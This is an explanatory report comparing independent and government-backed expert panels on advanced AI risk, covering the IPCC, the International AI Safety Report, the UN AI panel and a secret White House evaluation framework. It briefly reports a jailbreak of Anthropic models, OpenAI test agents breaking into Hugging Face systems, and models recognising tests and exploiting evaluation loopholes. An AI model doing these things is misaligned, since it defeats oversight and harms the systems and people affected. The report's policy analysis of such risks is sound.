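# Independent expert panels and the assessment of advanced AI risk

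## What is an independent expert panel, and how does it differ from a government-backed one?

An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess the evidence on a question and report their findings to decision-makers. Governments have used such panels for decades to judge the dangers of radiation, climate change and species loss, and since 2023 they have also sponsored panels on artificial intelligence (AI). In most cases, governments choose the members, commission the work or approve the text. Academics and civil society groups can also set up independent panels, which some people hope could judge the risks of advanced AI faster and more candidly than panels that answer to governments.

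A US government decision in 2026 shows the need for outside judgement. On 12 June, three days after the AI company Anthropic launched its flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from them, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everybody to be sure of complying. The reason for the order was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which let users scan code for security holes. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*, the government offered little documentation at first, and Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues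 (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, with no statutory process.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging who was right about the flaw, as is usually the case. Developers hold the results of their own tests, figures on how people use their models, and records of what has gone wrong. Much of this information is proprietary, and companies are reluctant to share it for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". The technology changes quickly, while evidence about new risks comes slowly, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, and one that moves early may act on a mistake. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are the most capable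 in existence, whether or not a company has released them. Concerns about these models include loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop them.

### Assessments, evaluations and audits

A government in this position might ask experts for several different things, which are easy to confuse.

A panel might want a *model evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For instance, researchers can give an AI agent a set of tasks and record how long a task it can finish. Repeating the test on successive models gives an estimate of how quickly that length doubles. According to Tucker and colleagues, the UN's AI panel relied on an estimate of this kind in its preliminary report.

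An *audit* checks whether a company or product meets a standard set in advance, and the result is a pass or a fail. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of check before high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe this check as certification before deployment.

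An *assessment* is a structured judgement by experts on what existing evidence shows, written for decision-makers. It draws on evaluations and audits, among other sources. The best-known example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its writers try to work out what other people's findings show as a whole, and run no tests of their own.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes synthesizing evidence, which means gathering it and sorting the strong from the weak, from forming consensus, in which a scientific field works out what it agrees on. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available and argues that nobody yet does the consensus work for AI policy. A fairly small independent panel of capable people can produce a good synthesis, but it can't create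 consensus just by working harder, because consensus needs a process that the rest of the field regards as its own.

### How the IPCC works

When most people imagine a panel for AI, they think of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was established in 1988 and has 195 member governments. The case for independent panels rests largely on objections to parts of the IPCC's procedure.

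After a meeting of experts has drafted an outline, the IPCC's member governments decide whether to have a report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (2013), governments and observer organisations then nominate possible authors. The Bureau, a committee that the member governments elect, chooses mostly from these nominations, though it may add experts it knows through their publications. It must aim for a mix of views, regions, genders and previous experience.

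The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a second draft for at least another eight weeks, and each government sends back a single combined set of comments. Review editors, usually two to four for each chapter, oversee the process to keep the result balanced. The authors work mainly from research published before a cut-off date. For the sixth and latest full report, a journal had to accept a study roughly one to three months before the authors completed the final draft, according to an IPCC factsheet on review (2024). When the final report appears, the IPCC also releases the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies to all of them, which few scientific bodies do.

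The IPCC is famous for the *line-by-line approval* of each report's Summary for Policymakers, in which government delegates go through the text with the scientists until they agree on every sentence. Governments "accept" the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, and the cover has to carry a notice that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail". An IPCC factsheet on approval (2021) defends the line-by-line stage on the ground that it makes the summary direct, clear and unambiguous, while the authors' presence keeps it true to the science. After acceptance, however, authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to bring them into line with the summary, so the scientific text can end up being changed to match the negotiated one.

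Scholars who study the IPCC describe political influence before the approval session as well as during it. *Governmental approval* describes governments objecting to terms such as "fossil fuel" as early as the outline, and *Politics of approval* lists the nomination of authors and the government review among the ways states shape what the IPCC writes. *Politics of approval* also reports that delegates often receive the final draft of the summary a day or even an hour before the session opens, so the session is their last chance to change it.

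The whole cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The IPCC selected its authors for the current cycle in August 2025, but by October 2026 governments had failed at six consecutive meetings to agree on when the reports should come out, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three reports in time for the UN's review of climate action in 2028. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want at least some of them later. Those who favour delay argue that the early schedule would squeeze the work into less than three years and that tying science to a diplomatic deadline politicises it, according to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Under the four timetables proposed in October,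 the earliest possible report would come out in April 2028 and the latest in July 2029. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work from stopping at the end of the month, but they postponed the timetable decision until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, conceded that work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions". The dispute does not concern the climate science itself, which shows that governments can delay a report without changing its text.

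### Degrees of independence

In this report, an *independent panel* is a group of experts that no government appoints, commissions or approves, regardless of who funds it. A university group funded by a government research grant could still count as independent. A *government-backed report* is an assessment that governments commission, or whose authors they appoint, even when the authors control the text. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is government-backed despite its name, because member states appoint its members.

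Government-backed panels differ a good deal from one another. The IPCC is at one end of the range, since governments approve its summary word by word. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on nature. Governments approve its summaries too, though usually in less detail. IPBES draws on indigenous and local knowledge and on some material from outside scientific journals.

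The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is backed by governments, but they do not approve its reports. The General Assembly created it in 1955 to assess how radiation affects people and the environment. Thirty-one member states each name experts to it, and governments supply data, request reports and comment on drafts. UNSCEAR does not set safety standards. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency draw on its findings when they write rules. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving UNSCEAR's neutrality for nearly seven decades.

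UNSCEAR is an encouraging precedent for giving scientists the final say, but its approach may not work for AI. Pouget and colleagues argue that governments can limit their involvement partly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries take part. AI has none of these advantages. Its science changes monthly, and states care about it mainly for its economic and military value. Velasco and colleagues, who admire UNSCEAR, add that it can be slow to respond to new issues.

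The *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers even more freedom over the text. Governments commissioned it and their nominees comment on drafts, but the chair decides what goes in. However, Pouget and colleagues observe that the UK government alone set these procedures for the first edition. The chair had full editorial control because one government granted it, which is a different kind of freedom from that of a chair whom no government could overrule.

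The self-constituted academic panel is the furthest removed from government. Its members choose each other, pick their own question and publish when they think they are ready. Governments can read its work but have no other role. Some arrangements fall between this and a government-backed panel, though nobody has tried them for AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes one in which a state could add a footnote of dissent but would need the support of two-thirds of a council of states to change the wording.

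### Who appoints, who pays, who edits, who supplies the data

A panel can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any panel rather than rate its independence on a single scale.

At the IPCC, governments nominate candidates and an elected Bureau selects the members. A self-constituted panel chooses its members without governments, but its founders will tend to invite people they know and respect, who may share their views. Either method can appoint members with competing interests. Tucker and colleagues compare how scientific bodies handle this. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual members' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

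Panels also differ in who funds them. UNSCEAR draws on the regular UN budget, one of the steadiest sources available. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions and support from UN agencies, and IPBES depends on a trust fund that it must keep refilling. Velasco and colleagues warn that this dependence may influence priorities or timelines. Independent panels also need funding, often from foundations, which may have their own views about AI.

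When most people call a panel independent, they mean that governments do not control the editing of its reports. This is the clearest advantage of a panel without governments, because no delegation can strike out a sentence. Whether governments use that power to soften findings, where they have it, is a separate question that requires evidence.

A panel that is independent of governments still has to rely largely on AI companies for evidence about frontier AI, even though it is assessing their products. In climate science, much of the evidence is in published research that anyone can check, and for radiation, governments provide a good part of it. Pouget and colleagues expect conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition to affect what AI companies share. Tucker and colleagues find this problem already present in the UN panel's preliminary report, which warns that developers conduct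 many of the safety assessments themselves, but bases its own claims about capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. An academic panel with full editorial freedom could have the same problem, and it might be worse off because a government can at least threaten to compel disclosure.

A panel of professors would meet the definition of independence if no state appointed its members or edited its reports. It may still be exposed to outside influence on two of the four counts, funding and information, if one foundation pays its salaries and four or five companies supply its facts.

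### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Independence is only worth having if it makes an assessment more useful. Researchers most often judge this using a framework that David Cash and colleagues set out in 2003 in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*. They argued that expert advice tends to have influence when its audience finds it *credible*, *salient* and *legitimate*. Advice is credible if it is scientifically sound and people believe it, salient if it answers a question that somebody is facing at the time, and legitimate if those affected feel that the process was fair and took their interests and views seriously.

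Cash and colleagues also observed that efforts to raise one of these qualities often lower another. For example, a government that has approved every line of a summary will find it hard to disown the summary later, so line-by-line approval increases legitimacy among states. But the procedure is slow, and it may reduce credibility if readers suspect that delegates bargained over the findings. A panel that admits only peer-reviewed studies gains credibility, but much of the important work in AI appears outside journals or never leaves the companies. Such a panel would have a long *evidence lag*, meaning that even the newest evidence in its report would be old by the time anyone used it. Including engineers from the leading companies would shorten the lag, but it would make the process look less fair to people who distrust those companies.

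Writers on AI panels disagree about the role of governments in the IPCC. Bommasani attributes the credibility of its process in part to governments' deep involvement in choosing experts and setting the scope, while the scientists keep their independence. Tucker and colleagues call government approval of the summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Part of the disagreement is that they are discussing different stages, and helping to choose the authors interferes less than rewriting their conclusions. But they also seem to have different readers in mind. A ministry's participation gives its minister reason to trust the process, but it may make a citizen or a scientist in another field trust it less.

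An independent AI panel would start with the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the IPCC. It could work quickly, which would make its findings salient, and nobody could claim that diplomats had written its summary. But it would initially lack standing with governments that had no say in it, especially those outside the few rich countries where AI researchers are concentrated. Pouget and colleagues think scientific rigour alone cannot make up for this, and that a panel also needs some meaningful representation of different perspectives. If they are right, a panel might have to give up some speed for those governments to listen to it.

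Academics have already built panels of this kind in other fields, so there is some evidence of how these trade-offs work out in practice.

| Body | Field | Founded | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | Nuclear weapons materials | 2006 | Reports on stocks and production; country studies |
| International Panel on Chemical Pollution | Chemicals and waste | 2008 | Scientific reports and position papers |
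| Lancet Countdown | Climate and health | 2016 | Annual report on a set of indicators |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Online information and its harms | 2023 | Syntheses of published research |

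## How do the government-backed reports on AI work, and what limits them?

Governments back two international reports on AI. The UK commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN General Assembly set up a panel of scientists that began publishing in July 2026. An independent panel would have to improve on both, which is harder than improving on the IPCC because no government approves the text of either report. Both are limited mostly by the evidence their writers can use and by their dependence on the governments that host or appoint them. Governments also assess AI in private, and the White House has refused to publish the rules it drew up for this in 2026.

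### The rules of the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the UK hosted about thirty governments at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

The UK government published the rules for the work in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It presented them as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, but unlike the IPCC's rules, they give the chair the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each country that attended the summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. The UN and the European Union also nominate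 members, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined later. If the chair can't bring the panel to agreement, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can add a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

A secretariat runs the process. It recruits writers for the chair to appoint, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Of the fourteen secretariat staff whom Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list in the second edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and five at Mila, the Quebec research centre that Bengio founded. The UK Crown owns the report's copyright.

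The UK's role in running the secretariat doesn't give British ministers a vote on the wording, and Bengio wrote in the first publication that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. But the secretariat proposes writers and sorts comments, so it can influence the report without changing the text itself. The report also depends on one country continuing to staff the secretariat. When the UK government released the first full edition, it promised in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. It was still doing so when the second edition came out a year later.

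### From the interim report to the second edition

Bengio's team finished an interim report in May 2024, six months after it was commissioned, in time for the second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the Delhi summit. Between the two full editions, the team published two shorter "key updates" because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

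| Publication | Date | Experts involved | Who nominated the advisory panel | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | General-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks |
| First full edition | January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | General-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
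| Key updates | October and November 2025 | A smaller team | Not applicable | Recent changes in the field |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

A team of more than 30 people wrote the chapters of the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The team then combined the chapters into one draft and sent it to the advisory panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept. According to the list of contributors, the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only".

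A government that objects to a sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* can send a comment, just as a company or charity can. At the IPCC, a government can hold up a sentence until the scientists agree to change it. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore already provides most of the protection against diplomats rewriting science that an independent panel would offer.

Some of the praise for the report comes from people who worked on it. Rishi Bommasani, who considers it the best synthesis available, was in the writing group for both the interim report and the second edition. Bommasani may well be right, but readers should know about the connection.

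### Published evidence, much of it from companies

The rules define the report as a synthesis of scientific literature. They allow high-quality sources that no journal has reviewed, because the field moves too fast for journals. The second edition's scenarios of where AI might be by 2030 also drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions.

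Accepting unreviewed sources makes a report more current, but it also lets in more material from the companies under assessment. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) marked a source with an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if it was a preprint and at least half of its authors worked for AI companies. Ten of the first nineteen references have an asterisk, and all ten are companies' descriptions of their own models. The proportion is probably lower further down the list, because the opening pages introduce the models. Still, an independent panel that reviewed the same literature would cite many of the same documents.

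Companies have also become more involved in the report. For the interim report, Bengio excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest (although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel came from the Sony Group). After it came out, he invited companies to submit evidence for the next one. By the second edition, 18 companies were reviewing the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

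Bringing in the companies helps because their staff know about systems that nobody else has seen and can warn the writers that a claim is out of date. But a reviewer can say that a sentence is wrong without revealing what the company knows. The rules contain no procedure for taking confidential evidence, which would be hard to use in a report that has to cite its sources. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the strict reliance on peer review that Pouget and colleagues warned about in 2024, but its writers still depend on what companies choose to make public.

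### No recommendations

The report is not allowed to recommend policies. Its writers can describe a safeguard, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and review the evidence on how well it works, but they cannot advise a government to require it.

This restriction probably helps to keep such different countries involved. China, India, Saudi Arabia and the members of the EU regulate AI differently, and their nominees could hardly sit on a panel whose chair told their governments to change their policies. It also protects the writers from accusations of choosing evidence to suit a policy. But it leaves readers in small ministries with a long account of what might go wrong and a list of things that might help, with no view on which to do first. A panel without governments could offer that view, but might lose readers who dislike the advice.

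### The Irish dissent

Only one member of the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland, recorded a differing view in the interim report. Bengio printed Seoighe's two objections on a page near the end.

Seoighe's first objection was that the report's tone was "excessively negative". The report mentioned that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever society did, and that this might weaken its effect on policymakers. Seoighe also objected to the report's coverage and wanted future reports to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to look at regulation as well as technical fixes. Seoighe said the lack of material on human rights assessments was a significant omission. Organisations carry out these assessments before building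 or using an AI system.

Seoighe did not dispute any particular finding, and the request for more on human rights would have lengthened the list of harms, so the first objection does not look like a government trying to soften a scientific finding. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Seoighe later described the job as that of a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, which is quite different from being a delegate with instructions.

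The dissent procedure worked as intended. The chair kept control of the text, and readers could see Seoighe's objections to it. But the procedure gave Seoighe no influence over later editions, and the series moved away from covering human rights. The second edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It left human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

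### The American refusal

The United States took part in the early reports. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, and the first full edition also named the department. In February 2026, however, Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States had declined to back the second edition. American officials had commented on earlier drafts of it.

TIME could not establish why, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to its questions. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

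The United States' refusal to back the report had little effect on the report itself. It carries a disclaimer that the text may not represent the views of any supporting government, so backing the report does not mean endorsing its findings. The big American AI companies still reviewed the draft, and American academics helped write it. But members of the advisory panel are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, had no nominee to do this.

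A government can withdraw its support from a report even if it has no power to edit the text. The United States lost little by withdrawing from Bengio's report because it had not approved it line by line, as governments do at the IPCC. An independent panel would face this problem with every government from the start.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel's main task is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting of governments. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

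The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose the panel's members. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General picked 40 people for their expertise, but also balanced regions, disciplines and genders and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members. The General Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026, with the United States opposed. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly will then have to appoint members again, so governments keep some power over who sits on the panel, though they have none over the text of its reports.

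Once appointed, the panel elects its own co-chairs and can publish short "thematic briefs" on any subject it thinks necessary. Staff from the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO support the work but do not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. As with Bengio's report, the members assess existing research and may not prescribe policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report divided the subject into seven areas, from the science of AI to farming, child safety and culture, and the panel put off its first comprehensive report until 2027. Forty people had four months to cover all seven areas, which limited the space they could give to catastrophic risk.

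A thematic brief can go deeper. The panel's first assessed an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and raised a graver worry about how companies train their agents. No government had to agree to the topic, timing or conclusions. The brief shows that a body with government appointees can criticise a leading company within months of an incident, which is much of what people hope for from an independent panel.

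The panel's critics worry more about its members than about UN interference. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the preliminary report did not make clear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the FAQ does not indicate that the public can read these disclosures. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. An independent panel could face the same complaint because it would recruit from the same small field.

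Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a more lasting difficulty. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, he argued that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. Institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. The American vote against the appointments suggests that the UN panel already has trouble on the political side.

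The two international reports also share some important people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the advisory panel for Bengio's interim report. This overlap makes it easier for the two to divide the work, but it also means that their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. A panel with different leaders could offer a more independent second opinion, which may be a stronger reason to have such a panel than freedom from government editing.

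### Assessment inside the White House

Some of the most important government assessments of AI never become reports. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which federal officials would examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, according to Fortune (2026). Officials' tests of a model's hacking abilities are classified.

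The order called for a written framework, and officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with invited companies, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Researchers, allied governments and uninvited companies did not learn what was in it. The same sources said the White House had no plans to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covered state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks and excluded open ones, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

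Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government sent it 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw the records, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it.

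On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the refusal letter, describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Most of the others are emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that some of the records contained confidential business information or legal advice. As of early November, the public knew only the framework's title, date and length, and what anonymous sources had told reporters.

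Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them, and hackers could use a precise account of which hacking abilities worry the National Security Agency. But these arguments do not obviously apply to the scheme's legal basis or the names of the participating companies, which Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also asks for. Protect Democracy also claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This claim is hard to reconcile with a scheme that companies can decline to join, although only ten days after the executive order, Anthropic received a mandatory order that led it to shut down its models.

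Officials may well learn more about a new model from this process than any scientific panel could. But nobody outside can check their judgement, and other governments cannot use it. If officials approve a dangerous model, or hold back a harmless one, outside scientists will have no findings to examine.

### The advantages of state backing

An independent panel would lack several things that governments provide, the most valuable of which is access to models. A state institute can test a system before its release and handle classified information about what it finds. Academics can do this only when a company or government invites them.

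Public funding also meant that Bengio did not have to raise money for a secretariat or persuade a foundation that the subject was worth a report. A government can keep paying for dull work that few donors would find attractive, such as collating comments from 29 countries.

Governments are also much better at getting other governments to listen. The UN panel could present its preliminary report to governments within a week of publication because the General Assembly had created the panel and the Geneva meeting together. According to Brookings, even the United States, which had opposed the appointments, took part in the meeting at working level and sent a White House adviser to speak. A group of professors could publish an equally good report without any minister having a reason to read it that week.

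Scientists can be candid even when a government backs their work. The UK government commissioned the second edition of Bengio's report and runs an institute that tests AI models, yet Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable testing before release had become harder. They warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

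The rules give Bengio's writers no special right to use the institute's own tests, although most of their secretariat is based there. The writers can cite a test once the institute has published it, and by then an independent panel can read it too.

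## Are independent panels faster?

Independence from governments has not reliably made expert panels faster. Two large academic assessments that needed no government approval took about four and six years, while the two government-backed bodies on AI each published a first report within about six months of starting work. Independent groups have also produced some of the quickest assessments on record, but they did so by asking narrow questions and settling their methods in advance.

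### Time to the first report

Several bodies outside AI are useful comparisons. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment was a UN-sponsored study of the state of the natural world, and the Global Energy Assessment did similar work on energy. The International Panel on Social Progress brought social scientists together to consider how societies could improve, and the Lancet Countdown tracks the effects of climate change on health. Within AI, Stanford University runs AI100, a hundred-year study of the field. The newest example is the Frontier Risk Report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

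| Body | Who runs or backs it | Launch | First report | Time taken | Time between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments | November 1988 | August 1990 | 21 months | 5 to 7 years |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | UN agencies and treaty bodies | June 2001 | March 2005 (main findings) | 3 years 9 months | Single assessment |
| Global Energy Assessment | Research institute | 2006 | June 2012 | About 6 years | Single assessment |
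| International Panel on Social Progress | Academics | 2014 | July 2018 | About 4 years | No fixed cycle |
| AI100 | Stanford University | December 2014 | September 2016 | 21 months | 5 years |
| Lancet Countdown | Academics, with a medical journal | November 2016 | October 2017 | Just under a year | 1 year |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | November 2023 | May 2024 (interim) | 6 months | About 1 year |
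| UN panel on AI | Governments | March 2026 (first meeting) | July 2026 (preliminary) | 4 months | About 1 year (planned) |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Non-profit | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | About 6 months |

The results depend partly on when the count begins. The UN panel's four months exclude the roughly six months between its creation and the appointment of its members. METR's three months run from 16 February, the start of the period the report covers, to publication on 19 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This period excludes whatever time METR needed to persuade four companies to cooperate.

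Both government-backed AI bodies also began with less than a full report. Bengio's team took almost fifteen months to produce its first full edition. According to Mila, the UN panel's next annual report is meant to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, more than a year after the panel first met. Both are still fast compared with the large academic assessments.

The IPCC's first report took only 21 months, even though governments approved its summary. Its later reports took much longer, so government approval can't fully explain the delay.

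### What sets the pace

The Global Energy Assessment shows how slow a panel can be even without diplomats. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna, established it in 2006. About 300 authors and 200 anonymous reviewers followed a process modelled on the IPCC's but without line-by-line approval. They covered almost all of energy policy, including fuel reserves, air pollution, city planning and access to electricity in poor countries. They also modelled 60 possible paths for the world's energy system and found that 41 could meet all the assessment's goals for climate, health, security and access.

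The finished book had 25 chapters. While it was being written, the price of solar panels fell steeply, and the Fukushima accident led Germany to bring forward the closure of its nuclear plants. A panel that takes six years risks publishing an outdated assessment, and the risk is greater for AI because it changes much faster than energy.

The breadth of the subject caused much of the delay. Each extra topic needs its own specialists, and somebody has to reconcile their chapters. The International Panel on Social Progress had a similar problem, with about 300 authors covering subjects from inequality to religion. By contrast, just over 30 people wrote the narrower second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel kept a broad scope and still met its deadline, but by covering its topics in less depth.

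Staffing also affects speed. Most people who write IPCC reports and large academic assessments are researchers who contribute unpaid, alongside their usual jobs. Bengio's writers had a secretariat, and METR does its assessments with full-time employees. An independent panel that relied on professors' spare time would probably be slower than either, however free it was from governments.

Review and approval take less time than many people think. The IPCC's two main rounds of review take about four months in total. The approval session for its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change took two weeks, after the authors had worked on the report for more than three years. Removing governments from that process would have saved a few months at most, since an independent panel would still want outside experts to read its drafts.

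Governments can cause longer delays before the writing is finished, as the IPCC's dispute over its current timetable shows. An independent panel avoids this risk because it sets its own schedule, but a schedule that nobody else depends on is easy to miss. Bengio's reports had to be ready for summits, the UN panel's for the Geneva meeting, and the IPCC's first report for a world climate conference in late 1990. Governments set these deadlines, which seem to have helped.

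### The Lancet Countdown

The Lancet Countdown is the clearest case of an academic panel that reports every year. It grew out of a commission on climate and health that the medical journal *The Lancet* published in 2015. In November 2016 its founders proposed indicators and invited comments, and in October 2017 they published results for 40 of them. The Countdown now tracks more than 50.

The indicators fall into five groups: health effects, adaptation, efforts to cut emissions, economics and finance, and public and political engagement. Each has a working group, which chooses a measure with a credible link to health and a data source that somebody will keep updating, then describes the method in an appendix. The following year the working group adds the new data, repeats the calculation and reports what has changed. The journal sends the report out for peer review and usually publishes it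 in the autumn, shortly before the UN's annual climate conference.

One indicator estimates how often heatwaves affect infants and people over 65. In recent editions, the researchers have defined a heatwave as at least two days when both the daily high and the nightly low are unusually high for the location. They combine a global map of these days with a map of where infants and older people live to get a total in person-days. The definition took some work, but repeating the calculation takes far less, so the annual report doesn't require 100 or more authors to reconsider the whole subject.

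The drawback is that the panel mostly sees what it has already decided to measure. Even a serious danger is hard to include if it has no long-running data set. The researchers often add indicators and improve old ones, but each change makes comparison with earlier years harder unless they can recalculate the earlier figures. An indicator also records a change without explaining it. If heat deaths fall in one country, readers cannot tell from the number alone whether air conditioning, a mild summer or better medical care was responsible.

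These drawbacks would be greater for AI. A panel that had fixed its indicators in 2023 might have followed exam scores closely but had no measure of models' ability to recognise that they were being tested, which Bengio's team now considers a serious obstacle to safety testing. A yearly set of indicators would suit questions that stay the same, such as how many companies let outsiders test their models before release.

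### World Weather Attribution

World Weather Attribution works faster still. Since the mid-2010s, this group of climate scientists has estimated how much climate change affected particular heatwaves, droughts and floods, usually within days or weeks. It can do this because it applies the same method to each event, and journals have already reviewed that method. The group published its procedure in 2020 and a longer discussion of common mistakes in 2021.

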